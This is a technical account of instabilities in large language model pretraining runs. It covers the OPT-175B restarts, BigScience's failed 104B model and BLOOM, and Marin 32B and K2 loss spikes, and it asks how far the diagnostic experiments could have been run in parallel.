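| 11.6 | Batches skipped if the gradient norm passed 1.0 | The first instability |
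| 11.7 | New data, higher weight decay, shorter memory in Adam | The first instability |
| 11.8 | Weight decay restored, clipping off | A poor result from 11.7, presumably |
| 11.9 | Settings of 11.7 with clipping on, learning rate 6 × 10⁻⁵ | A poor result from 11.8, presumably |
| 11.10 | New activation function, reordered multiplication | A suspicion of overflow |

Restart 11.10 came closest to testing a hypothesis about the mechanism. The team trained in fp16, and its activation function, GELU, is often computed with a formula that contains a cube. An input of 41 is harmless, but 41³ is 68,921, which is over the fp16 limit. The engineers replaced GELU with ReLU, which only sets negative inputs to zero. They also changed the order of a multiplication, using the identity

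n(A · B) = (√n A) · (√n B)

If n is 0.01 and A · B comes to 100,000, the left side overflows before n scales it down. On the right side, each factor is scaled down first, so the product is only 1,000 and doesn't overflow. Both changes follow from the same suspicion, and anyone who had that suspicion could have tried them on the first day. Training continued after 11.10, but the team couldn't tell whether the model was learning anything.

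The team could have tested most of the settings in the table in one parallel round. The restarts covered three learning rates, four clipping settings, two weight decays and two values of the Adam constant, which makes 48 combinations. At 300 steps each, testing all of them would have taken 80 hours on the one cluster and cost about $200,000. On 48 clusters, it would have taken 100 minutes and cost the same, assuming the same hourly price. But that would have required 49,000 A100s, and it is unclear where the team could have found that many in November 2021.

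A grid of short runs would have eliminated bad settings without showing that any of the others were safe for 143,000 steps. The first instability appeared quickly because the learning rate was so high, and a lower rate might be stable for 300 steps but fail at 30,000.

### Run 12 and the hardware

By mid-November the team needed 33 days to train the model, plus time to evaluate it before the end of the year, and had no strong evidence that run 11's settings would work. So the engineers abandoned those settings and copied GPT-3 and Megatron as closely as they could. They removed the NormFormer layers, changed the parameter initialization, and set weight decay to 0.1, gradient clipping to 1.0 and the peak learning rate to 12 × 10⁻⁵, which was still twice GPT-3's.

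This was a mitigation, and with so many simultaneous changes, nobody could say afterwards which part of run 11 had been at fault. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to a later stage of training, warns against this and recommends one hypothesis and one change per version. The advice is sound for a team with one cluster and plenty of time, but it is hard to stick to. Even in the guide's own example, the last version changed the learning rate, its schedule and three other settings together.

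Hardware then became the main problem. Twelve of the first seventeen restarts of run 12 followed lost GPUs, GPU software errors, hangs, a communication error or a slowdown. Over two months, Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 hosts cycled out of the cluster. From the difference, they estimate 70 or more automatic restarts, assuming about one bad host per restart. Manual and automatic restarts together come to nearly two a day. An online discussion started by nharada quotes a logbook entry about the cloud provider accidentally deleting the entire cluster.

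*OPT-175B*, a page that collects public figures on the run, dates it from November 5 to January 6 and calculates that the job was running for 52% to 59% of the time. It gives a range because Zhang puts the length at 56 days, while those dates span 63. Run 11 may account for the seven-day difference.

For a manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran diagnostic tests to find the bad nodes, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint. Each machine can run its own tests at the same time as the others, so finding a faulty node this way takes one round of tests regardless of cluster size. More engineers would have made the on-call shifts easier, but automation would have saved more time. The tests missed some faults. At Stanford, Zhang reportedly described a hardware problem that the team could not reproduce.

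### The loss scale and the activations

The loss also diverged during training. Zhang and colleagues noticed that this tended to happen when the loss scale (the factor that keeps small fp16 gradients from vanishing) crashed toward zero and the activations in the final layer grew sharply.

They plausibly form a causal chain. Large activations can produce gradients too big for fp16. Each overflow lowers the loss scale, typically by half, so sixteen overflows without a recovery take it from 65,536 to 1. Below 1, the scale shrinks gradients instead of enlarging them, so more of them become zero and less information is available for updating the model's weights.

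The correlation doesn't show where the causal chain starts. Resetting the scale was a partial test, because a reset should cure the divergence if the low scale is the whole problem. Resets rescued some runs and not others, which suggests that the low scale was often a symptom. *Numbat* (2026), an account of building machine-learning software from scratch, describes a similar collapse whose causes are known. A fault in how the parameters were initialized amplified a fault in where the software switched number formats, and together they drove the scale down. A control run in 32-bit arithmetic recovered within seven steps, which hid the problem.

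At restart 12.16 the engineers lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3. Suppose a normal gradient has a norm of 0.2 and a bad batch produces a gradient with a norm of 3. Lowering the cap reduces the bad gradient from five times the size of a normal one to one and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report that the lower cap helped early in training. The fallback was to reset Adam's running averages of the gradients and warm up the learning rate again.

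With four clusters, the team could have tried a lower cap, a reset scale, a wiped optimizer and a lower learning rate at the same time from the same checkpoint, because none of these changes needs the result of another. But the rule the team eventually used for choosing checkpoints came from experience. The engineers learned to restart from a point where the scale was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink instead of growing. They could hardly have known to look for that pattern before watching several divergences.

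### The optimizer that never changed

After restart 12.34, the engineers tried to get rid of Adam. They wanted to use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler method that moves the parameters directly along the latest gradient. Instead of installing a new optimizer in the middle of a run, they tried to make Adam imitate it. Leaving out some corrections, Adam's update is

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

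where m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is normally a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The team set ε to 100, which swamps √v, so that the denominator is always about 100. Multiplying the learning rate η by 100 cancels that out and leaves θ ← θ − η · m. The last step was to set β₁, which controls how much of the past m remembers, to zero. Then m is just the latest gradient, and Adam has become SGD.

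But β₁ had stayed at its usual value of 0.9 instead of changing to zero. At 0.9, m averages roughly the last ten gradients, so restarts 12.35 to 12.40 did not test what the team intended, and the team threw out the results. Restart 12.41 used real SGD and brought no improvement, but it was also a poor test, because a bug had disabled weight decay and the learning rate was probably too low. Zhang and colleagues say only that progress soon stalled and that they went back to Adam.

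The seven restarts were sequential only because the team found the mistakes one after another. A one-step comparison with ordinary SGD on a toy model would have exposed the β₁ error in seconds, and a similar check would have caught the missing weight decay.

The suspicion that Adam was at fault may have been right. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), including Zhang and Roller, argue that Adam can enter a state in which its updates are large but almost unrelated to the direction that would reduce the loss. They expect this more often in deep models with large batches, and support the theory with observations from training runs of models with 7 to 546 billion parameters. The paper appeared fifteen months after OPT-175B finished training. Its theory is a candidate explanation, which the failed SGD test neither supports nor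 undermines.

### Lowering the learning rate

From restart 12.42 on, the team's one remedy for a diverging loss was to roll back to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate. In units of 10⁻⁵, they cut the rate from 9.0 to 6.0, which finally matched GPT-3's, and then to 5.4 and 4.0. At 12.51 they raised it back to 6.0, but soon lowered it to 4.5 and, by 12.53, to 3.0. The model reached step 143,000.

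This part of the work was the most sequential. Researchers can't study a divergence late in training until the model gets there, and the model got there only because the previous rollback had worked. With more clusters, the team could have shortened each episode by trying several learning rates from the same checkpoint at once, but they would still have had to resolve one divergence before reaching the next.

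A team with enough money could have avoided the chain by starting five complete runs on the first day, with peak learning rates from 12 × 10⁻⁵ down to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and keeping the best one that didn't diverge. At $2,500 an hour, each run would have cost about $2 million for 33 days. This would probably have produced a finished model sooner, but it would not have explained the divergences beyond confirming that a lower learning rate helps.

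### Processors, people and ideas

Someone at Stanford asked why the team was so small. According to a listener's notes, Zhang answered that many others had helped, but that a stretch of training took weeks and only one could run at a time, so extra people would have been wasted. When asked how the team told a bug from a bad setting or a hardware fault, she said there was no good method except trial and error. According to Teague's minutes, the team also had no formal process for systematic experiments and made most decisions by debate.

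All this supports the objection that the team worked in sequence mainly because it was short of processors, rather than because each test depended on the last. According to the abstract of the Stanford talk, which Fu (2023) circulated beforehand in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, the experiments look "haphazard" because there wasn't enough compute time to test every choice. The objection seems right for October and for run 11. Most of those tests could have started together, but they had to wait their turn on one machine.

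The team could not have moved much of that queue to small models. Zhang told the workshop that many of the problems were hard to reproduce at smaller scales, and she guessed at Stanford that serious instability begins at around 70 billion parameters. One possible proxy was the 66-billion-parameter model the team also trained, which needs 38% as much computation per token as OPT-175B. The team found it even less stable than the larger model, but it is unclear whether it failed for the same reasons.

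The objection is weaker for the later divergences, and it doesn't account for the mistakes that more clusters wouldn't have helped catch. The escape characters, the tensor-parallel bug, the β₁ setting and the missing weight decay were errors in code or data that one person could have checked with at most a few GPUs. Zhang's answer about team size holds for people waiting to use the cluster, but not for people reading the code before it ran.

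Extra people might also have suggested replaying the run in bf16 from a checkpoint just before a divergence, a test that was missing from the list and didn't depend on any earlier result. The A100 supports bf16, whose wider range makes the overflows behind a collapsing loss scale much less likely, and the BLOOM team later chose it for that reason. Zhang called the failure to use bf16 an oversight, and an audience member at the workshop pointed out that fp16 was known to be unstable.

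## The BigScience records: the failed 104B model and BLOOM-176B

In the fall of 2021, while Meta's engineers were restarting the first runs of OPT-175B, BigScience was having similar trouble on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. BigScience was an open research collaboration, started by the AI company Hugging Face and French language researchers, that wanted to build a large multilingual model and publish the whole process. It first ran a practice model with 104 billion parameters to learn how to deal with instabilities. The engineers spent several months on this model but never got it to train stably. BigScience then succeeded with BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that trained from March to July 2022 with few problems.

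The BigScience team tried one idea after another on the 104B model, but for BLOOM it changed everything it suspected at once.

### Nine changes to the 104B model

The last settings the team saved, in *tr8-104B.slurm*, put the 104B model on 512 V100 GPUs, in fp16, with English text from OSCAR, a collection scraped from the web. Each job could run for at most 20 hours, so a longer experiment was a chain of jobs, each resuming from the previous checkpoint. These are the main changes the engineers tried:

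| Change | What happened | What the test needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller initial weights | Runs got past the first few thousand steps | Nothing |
| Learning rate halved to 3 × 10⁻⁵ (experiment 11) | Helped, but a huge spike at step 11,500 took about 2,000 steps to recover | Nothing |
| Rollback, then skipping the data around the failure | Got past some failures | A failure to roll back from |
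| Layer norm after the embedding | Helped a lot with spikes that had been fatal | An idea from outside |
| New random seed | The trouble usually moved elsewhere | Nothing |
| Adam's β₂ cut from 0.999 to 0.95 | No cure | Nothing |
| Longer warmup | No cure | Nothing |
| Different ratio of width to depth | No cure | Nothing |
| Curriculum learning | No cure | Nothing |

β₂ controls how far back Adam's running average of squared gradients reaches, and this change shortened it from roughly 1,000 steps to 20. Curriculum learning here meant training on short sequences first. It looked promising because *Curriculum Learning* (2022) had found that longer sequences made training less stable, but the evidence came from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. BigScience Workshop (2024), in *BLOOM*, adds that changes to weight decay and gradient clipping didn't help either, and that a run usually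 failed again some time after a rollback.

The evidence on each change is weak because the engineers kept some changes while they tested others. The last settings file still has β₂ at 0.95, although that setting hadn't solved the problem. Halving the learning rate had helped, but the file has it back at 6 × 10⁻⁵.

### Why the initial weights were too large

Megatron, the training code, fills a new model with random weights whose typical size is 0.02 by default. Whether that is too big depends on the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum

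y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where n is the width. If the inputs have a typical size of 1 and the weights are random with a typical size of σ, the sum has a typical size of σ√n, since random terms partly cancel. The 104B model had a width of 11,600. With σ at 0.02, the outputs have a typical size of 2.15, so each such operation about doubles the size of the signal. Normalization inside the model undoes some of this growth but not all of it.

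The engineers found a better value in *Transformers without Tears*, a 2019 paper, which leads to the formula

σ = √(2/(5n))

For n = 11,600 this gives 0.00587, which they rounded to 0.006. The formula keeps σ√n at about 0.63 at any width. At a width of 2,048, the default of 0.02 gives 0.91, which is harmless, so a small proxy run would have passed with the default setting and the fault would have appeared only at full width. But anyone who suspected the initial weights could have found the fault with this calculation before running any experiment.

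This fault also hid the effects of other changes. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* reports that no 104B run got beyond the first few thousand steps until the engineers reduced the initial weights. A longer warmup or a lower β₂ might have prevented a later divergence, but nobody could have seen that in a run that was going to fail early. This seems to be a reason to work in sequence, fixing the initial weights before testing anything else. The team could instead have tested the changes in parallel by running every test twice, once with each size of initial weights. That would have doubled the number of tests but saved a round. However, it works only if someone already suspects the initial weights, and people rarely suspect a default setting.

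### Which experiments waited

By September 24, 2021, the engineers were uploading their training logs to a public repository, BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* (2021). Each log's file name includes its job's start time, so readers can work out which experiments overlapped.

| Experiment | First job started | Last job started | Hours until the next experiment listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | September 30 | October 2 | 51 |
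| 6 | October 4 | October 5 | 116 |
| 8 | October 10 | October 11 | 35 |
| 9 | October 13 | October 14 | 4 |
| 10 | October 15 | October 17 | 11 |
| 11 | October 18 | November 1 | 34 |
| Trial of the bitsandbytes library | November 3 | November 3 | 32 |
| 12-a | November 5 | November 7 | 113 |
| 12-e | November 12 | November 17 | – |

If every job had the 20-hour limit, experiments separated by a gap of more than 20 hours can't have overlapped. Only two gaps are shorter. The last log of experiment 9 is about a quarter of the size of the matching log from experiment 10, and the last log of experiment 10 is a little over half the size of the matching log from experiment 11. These sizes are consistent with someone stopping each job just before starting the next experiment, so the experiments in the table apparently ran one at a time.

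Most of the experiments lasted between one and three days. Experiment 11 lasted two weeks, including some time spent waiting for machines. On October 23, BigScience logged six launches about a minute apart that all left nearly empty files, and the next working job began 22 hours later. Jean Zay was a shared machine, and an earlier BigScience run with 13 billion parameters had sometimes waited 30 hours in the queue. More investigators would not have shortened such waits.

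The logs for experiment 12-e begin with the same four files as those for 12-a, so 12-e apparently branched from where 12-a stopped. The lettering suggests three more branches, 12-b, 12-c and 12-d. These could have run in parallel, but nearly five days passed between the last job of 12-a and the first new job of 12-e, which was also enough time to run them one by one.

### Four experiments on one cluster

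The team had only one large allocation of GPUs. As with OPT-175B, this is the obvious explanation for the queuing, though it is less convincing for the early failures. The 104B model was too large for one machine, so the engineers divided its layers among 32 groups of four GPUs. Text passes through the groups as on an assembly line, which is called pipeline parallelism. A complete copy of the model took up 128 GPUs, and the cluster held four copies, each processing a quarter of the batch.

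An assembly line with 32 stations needs m + 31 turns to process m sequences. According to the settings file, the batch started at 16 sequences and grew by 16 at a time. For roughly the first 2,950 steps, each of the four copies of the model therefore received four sequences and needed 35 turns, with most of its GPUs idle most of the time. A single copy processing all 16 sequences would have needed 47 turns. The engineers could have divided the cluster into four and run four experiments side by side in 34% more time than one experiment took on the whole cluster.

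This assumes that the early experiments used the same layout and batch schedule, and it ignores the time machines spend exchanging data. The benefit of splitting the cluster shrinks as the batch grows. At 32 sequences, a quarter of the cluster would have been 62% slower than the whole. By step 11,500, when the batch had passed 400 sequences, it would have been more than three times slower. But the runs with oversized initial weights were failing in the first few thousand steps, when splitting would have worked best.

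There was less to gain for later failures. The spike at step 11,500 came after about 1.3 million of the planned 300 million sequences, less than half a percent of the way through training. A team that needs days or weeks to get that far can't learn much by experiment about the rest of the run.

### An idea from outside

A model's embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers. Embedding layer norm rescales that list to a standard size before it reaches the first main layer, so an unusual token can't send an unusually large signal through the model. The engineers got the idea from bitsandbytes, a software library whose accompanying paper appeared in October 2021. BigScience's *tr8b-104B-logs* dates a trial, apparently the first, to November 3, after the last job of experiment 11 had started. The 104B runs were under way by late September, before that paper appeared, so a team of any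 size could hardly have included this test in the first round. The new layer also has its own weights, so the engineers had to include it from the start of training and couldn't test it by rolling a failing run back to a checkpoint.

Later theory supports this choice. *Spike No More* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2023) traces exploding gradients to two causes and proposes preventing them by combining an initialization method with a simple change to the embeddings. BigScience had already arrived at changes to initialization and the embeddings by trial and error. If the 104B model had both causes, fixing one would have left the other, so testing changes one at a time could have made a useful change look like a failure.

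### Changing everything at once

For BLOOM, the team switched to bf16, used much cleaner data and kept the embedding layer norm. Training had a single loss spike, and *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* says the model recovered from it in 200 steps.

In all, at least seven things differed between the two runs. The engineers also made the initial weights smaller still, using √(1/(3n)), which is 0.00482 for BLOOM's width of 14,336. They had newer GPUs and a new model shape. They replaced the usual way of representing each token's position in the text with ALiBi, which *BLOOM* credits with smoother training.

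The published accounts credit different changes for BLOOM's stability. The *BLOOM* paper states that bf16 "proved to solve the instability problem", but a single run with so many changes cannot prove that. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* credits bf16, the data and the embedding norm together, while its companion chapter on avoiding instabilities calls the smaller initial weights one of the crucial reasons. Each account is plausible and consistent with BLOOM's smooth loss curve.

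The earlier 13-billion-parameter run, which also used fp16 and OSCAR, offers a little more evidence. In August 2021 its loss jumped from 2.8 to 8.7 within about 20 steps and took some 500 steps to recover. The engineers discussed the cause but didn't settle on one. The run recovered from all its spikes, some of them huge, so fp16 and dirty data weren't enough to ruin a model of that size. Either they do more harm in a larger model, or something else, such as the initial weights, caused much of the 104B model's trouble.

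The most informative test would have been to train the failing 104B model in bf16 and change nothing else. If it then trained stably, the number format was the cause. Because the original run failed so early, the test might have given an answer within days. But V100s don't support bf16, and the team got its A100s only shortly before BLOOM had to start. A short replay in 32-bit arithmetic was probably possible on the V100s, though slow. The team could also have tested the data without waiting for new hardware, using cleaner English collections that were already public, such as the Pile.

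By the time the A100s arrived, the team barely had enough computing time to separate the causes. It had the GPUs for 18 weeks, or 1,161,216 GPU-hours without the spare machines, and used 1,082,990, which left about eight and a half days on the whole cluster. About another eight days went to training on an extra 25 billion tokens, so there was room for perhaps two weeks of experiments. Testing three changes in every combination takes eight runs, which at two days each would have filled all of that time. Bundling the fixes took one round and worked, so it was clearly the right decision for a team that wanted a model more than an explanation.

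### The price of a fix nobody may have needed

The team knew that embedding layer norm reduced accuracy. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports results for models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens with and without it. Average accuracy on 27 tasks that the models had not trained for was 43.46% without the extra layer and 42.24% with it.

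Adding the layer lowered the model's score by 1.22 points, which is about 12% of its margin above the 33.3% expected from random guessing. That loss is larger than the 0.67 points the same model gained when training went from 112 billion to 300 billion tokens.

It isn't certain that the layer hurt BLOOM as it hurt the smaller model. The *BLOOM* paper warns that results at 1.3 billion parameters may not carry over, because models above about 6.7 billion start to behave differently internally. It also says bf16 may have made the layer unnecessary, since the experiments that recommended it all used fp16. Le Scao and colleagues thought the layer might be worth keeping as a precaution because models of more than 100 billion parameters were so unstable. Without knowing which fix had worked, BigScience couldn't safely drop the layer, so it had to accept any harm the layer did until the end of the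 run, as would anyone who copied the recipe.

### Hangs, crashes and spare machines

The two months before BLOOM's launch were the hardest part of the project, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. The engineers were still debugging new bf16 code when they found that training hung when it ran on all 48 machines, although it had worked on fewer. Two changes stopped the hangs. The engineers turned off asynchronous launches, so the main processor waited for each piece of GPU work to finish instead of handing it over and moving on. They also split the optimizer's parameters into smaller groups, which the *BLOOM* paper explains as a way to avoid using too much memory on the main processors.

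The first change was a mitigation. It alters the timing of all operations, so it can stop two of them from blocking each other without revealing which two. The hang was also hard to investigate further in parallel, because it appeared only at full size and there was only one full-size cluster.

Finding where a program is stuck is much easier to split into parallel work. *Diagnosing Hangings and Deadlocks in Multi-Node Multi-GPU Python Programs* describes py-spy, a tool that prints a running process's chain of function calls, with the current one at the top. Its example, from the same software that BLOOM used, shows a process stuck while broadcasting the total loss to the other GPUs. An engineer can collect such traces from all 384 processes at once, which often narrows a hang down to a few lines of code. The traces don't show why the other processes failed to respond.

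Sometimes the engineers lacked the information they needed. In August 2021 a job in the 13-billion-parameter run crashed with a GPU memory error. The scheduler then started the next job on the same faulty machine, and that job crashed immediately. The engineers suspected a bad GPU, but the error message didn't identify the machine, so they couldn't exclude it and had to ask the supercomputer's administrators. They responded by giving each machine its own log file, which would have let them identify the faulty machine from its file name.

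During BLOOM's training, one or two GPUs failed each week. The team saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each failure lost an hour and a half of training on average, or at most about 2% of the week in total. Four of the 52 machines were spares. When a machine failed, the run moved to a spare automatically and the administrators replaced the faulty GPU later, so training didn't have to wait for the repair. The OPT-175B engineers had often had to pause training while they looked for the bad machine. Software problems stopped BLOOM's training for longer. A deadlock in the data-loading code and a shortage of disk space were among those that each stopped it for 5 to 10 hours.

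### 1,200 participants, one person on watch

More than 1,200 people registered as participants in BigScience, and hundreds contributed directly to something it released. They formed 30 working groups, on subjects from biomedical text to law. Few, if any, public collaborations on a single language model have been larger, but very little of the group's effort went into diagnosing failures. Slightly more than six full-time Hugging Face employees ran the training, with help from volunteers in the engineering group and from the companies that made the software. Usually one person watched the BLOOM run, and several people troubleshot together only a few times.

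That doesn't show that a larger group wouldn't have helped with the 104B model, since BigScience never tried one. Some obstacles were practical rather than inherent to diagnosis. For example, the job scheduler let only the person who had started a job stop it, so the team had to build a switch that let colleagues do so.

Most of the useful ideas came from people outside the core team. The embedding fix came from the bitsandbytes library. Corby Rosset suggested reordering a multiplication to avoid overflow, which the OPT-175B team also tried. The Microsoft and NVIDIA engineers who developed the training software had meanwhile trained a 530-billion-parameter model on a cluster that BigScience didn't have, in effect running part of the experiment in parallel. They advised BigScience to give up fp16, and one of them, Olatunji Ruwase of Microsoft, then wrote the optimizer code that made bf16 training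 possible.

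## The Marin 32B and K2 records: repairs to runs that kept going

BigScience's 104B model never trained stably, so each failed experiment took the team days and produced nothing usable. Several later teams have published records of a milder problem, in which the loss spikes but the model keeps learning. A team can then test a repair on the main run, and even if the repair fails, the model has usually improved in the meantime. Testing repairs one at a time therefore wastes little time, at least until the run fails to recover from a spike.

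### Spikes that seemed harmless

Marin, an open lab that started at Stanford University, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025 and published its logs as it went. The model copied Llama 3's design, and each batch held about 34 million tokens. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the lab was down to one full-time engineer by June, and on most days one person kept the run going.

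The loss spiked more often in Marin's 32B run than in its earlier 8B run. When the lab posted the curve, some people replied that the run was doomed, and others thought it was probably fine. The loss recovered quickly after each spike, and the model was well ahead of the lab's other models for the compute it had used. So the team carried on and added precautions.

| Step | Repair | Result | What the test needed first |
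|---|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Gradient cap cut from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued | Logs of normal gradient norms |
| 72,200 | Unusually large updates clipped | Spikes continued, perhaps milder | Logs of update sizes |
| Before 80,000 | Steps with unusually large updates skipped | Spikes continued, perhaps milder | A tip from outside |
| About 80,000 | The step at the bad spike skipped | No cure | The bad spike |
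| 80,000 | Optimizer state rebuilt | Stable for a few thousand steps, then spikes | The bad spike |
| 80,000 | Adam replaced with Muon, a newer optimizer | Looked good, then the loss climbed | The bad spike |
| 80,000 | QK norm added | Spikes stopped | Nothing |

The first cap on gradient norms, 1.0, was too loose to do much because the norms were normally around 0.2. Capping gradients also doesn't directly limit updates. If Adam's running average of squared gradients is out of date, a modest gradient can still produce an oversized update. The Marin team noticed that updates always jumped before the loss did, so they added a filter that compared the size of each update with the last 128 and shrank any that was more than two standard deviations above their average. Someone then accidentally switched the filter off for part of the time between steps 74,000 and 80,000.

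Around step 80,000 the loss jumped again. The spike was small, but this time the loss did not return to its earlier level, and the team didn't know why. Skipping the offending step didn't help, and neither did the new optimizer or rebuilding the optimizer state. The team then added QK norm to the half-trained model, kept the other weights and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. This stopped the spikes. The loss jumped at the switch but caught up within 200 to 300 steps, which was about 6.5 billion tokens according to the report written at the time, or about 10 billion according to the later retrospective.

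Marin concludes in the retrospective that the instability came from the model's attention. The main evidence is that the spikes stopped after the attention was changed, but the fix also included a new warmup. A second branch with the warmup and the old attention would have separated their effects. Even so, the conclusion is probably right, because 1,000 steps of warmup seem unlikely to have prevented spikes for the next 79,000. It is less clear what set off the bad spike. The lapse in the update filter may have contributed, and a replay from step 74,000 with the filter on would have tested that.

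### Which repairs could have started on the same day

The last four repairs in the table all branched from about the same point, and none used another's result. GitHub numbers issues sequentially, and Marin's issues for Muon, the rebuilt optimizer and QK norm are 1380, 1390 and 1395, so the team probably had all three ideas within a short time. With four clusters, it could have tried all four repairs on the same day.

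Marin 32B had one cluster, a slice of 1,024 Google TPU v4 chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each step required roughly 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 45 seconds at half of the chips' peak speed. The model with QK norm therefore caught up in about three hours. The failed branches took longer to judge, because one looked healthy for a few thousand steps before it relapsed. If each branch needs 2,000 steps, or 25 hours, then four branches take about four days in sequence and one day on four clusters. The whole run took roughly a hundred days at that speed, so three more clusters would have shortened it by about 3%.

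Splitting the one cluster into quarters would have saved no time. Each branch would have run at about a quarter of the speed, so all four would have finished after four days. Trying the repairs one at a time in random order takes two and a half days on average, because the team can stop when one works. Marin tried the right one last, which is the only case in which splitting would have been as fast. In the early BigScience runs, much of the cluster was idle, so splitting it would have slowed each branch much less.

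The longer delay came before the bad spike. The run went through 23,600 steps, or about 12 days, between the first tightened cap and the switch to QK norm. A branch with QK norm would have made sense at any point in that period, since other labs had already reported that it prevented spikes. The team had considered QK norm but decided against it because the 8-billion-parameter run and trials at 22 and 70 billion had been smooth without it. Those proxy runs were misleading here. Persuading the team to try QK norm earlier would have helped more than extra clusters. Most of the 12 days weren't wasted, though, because the model kept learning and the team kept its weights.

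### Rising losses in cooldowns

Near the end of training, teams often lower the learning rate and switch to better data, a phase called a cooldown. While its 8-billion-parameter model was still training, Marin ran side branches to see whether a deeper cooldown would make the model easier to fine-tune. In one branch, the learning rate fell from 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ over about 100 billion tokens. The training loss slowly rose when it should have fallen.

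Marin first tried resetting the optimizer and removing weight decay, but neither worked. A new branch with a higher final learning rate and slightly different data had the same problem. The team then reran that branch, recorded the norm of each part of the model, and found that the output layer was exploding. *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* adds that this began only once the learning rate was low, and that the loss did not rise until well after the layer's gradient had exploded. Someone who looked for the cause where the loss turned upward would have looked too late in the run.

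The output layer gives every possible next token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 2 and 1 give two tokens probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The ordinary loss therefore doesn't prevent the scores from drifting. Z-loss does, by adding a penalty that in its usual form is

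λ (log Z)², where Z = e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …

and the s values are the scores. With Marin's λ of 10⁻⁴, the penalty is about 0.0005 for the small scores and 1.05 for the large ones, which is enough to push them back down. The team tried z-loss in a quick test and then in a full rerun of the branch, and the loss stopped rising.

The diagnosis took two rounds, because measuring the norms led to the idea of using z-loss. Marin could have tested its earlier guesses while measuring the norms. The measurement may not have needed a new run, since comparing the output layer in checkpoints from before and after the failed cooldown would probably have shown how much it had grown. The main run never had to wait for this work, and the fix was ready before its final cooldown. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* records that z-loss seemed harmless in a separate test, and the 32-billion-parameter run used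 it from the start.

That larger run had different trouble in its cooldown. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, but the loss on held-out text didn't change. A damaged model would normally do worse on both, so the team suspected the order of the data. Its code shuffled N items by reading them in the order

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

This visits every item once as long as a and N have no common factor, but it can shuffle badly. With a = 3 and b = 0, the first items are 0, 3, 6 and 9, which sit close together in the original file. Printing the first few thousand positions on a laptop would have revealed a bad choice of a before training began.

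The same cooldown produced a model that scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Test questions had leaked into the training data from a cached file in a different format from the usual test, and the model had apparently become worse at the usual format. The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with a better shuffle and different math data. The score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, though the new data may account for some of that. At 45 seconds per step, the repeat took about 17 days. Someone with no access to the cluster could have found both faults.

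Marin has since started publishing predictions of its results. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the lab published a predicted loss of 2.252 before launching a 129-billion-parameter model, and that the model's actual loss was lower. Comparing a run with a prediction like this could expose a fault that makes a model learn badly without causing any spikes.

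### A definition of a spike

Marin's engineers judged spikes mostly by eye. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi has published a definition that anyone can apply to a training log. The institute used it in *K2-V2* (2025), on a model with 70 billion parameters, and again in *K2-Horizon*. For each step, the definition gives the loss a z-score:

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here m is the median loss over a recent window lasting 1% of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the losses in the window and their running median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. A z-score above 5 counts as a spike.

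Suppose the window holds five losses, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91, and the running median has been steady at 0.89. The distances from it are 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, so the MAD is 0.01. A new loss of 0.95 has a z-score of 0.06/0.0148, or about 4, which is too low to count as a spike, but a loss of 0.97 has a z-score of 5.4 and does count. Using medians keeps one spike from hiding the next. If the last of the five losses had been 5.4, the median and the MAD would be the same, but the mean would have risen to 1.79, and a following loss of 1.07 would have looked low.

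Both teams used the z-score only to analyze runs afterwards, and their live monitors used fixed thresholds. In *K2-Horizon*, the monitor checked every half hour for ten consecutive steps with losses all above 0.97 and at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. This rule ignores brief spikes, which usually correct themselves. *K2-V2* reserves rollbacks for wide spikes because those sometimes made the model worse at later tasks. Fixed thresholds can become outdated during a run. When the largest *K2-Horizon* model moved to new training data, its ordinary loss rose to about 1, above the 0.97 threshold.

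### Same batches, different spikes

*K2-Horizon* applies the z-score to all six of its models, including training that the team later discarded in a rollback, which here means returning to a checkpoint more than 250 steps back.

| Model (parameters) | Steps | Spikes in kept training | Spikes in discarded training | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
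| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 |

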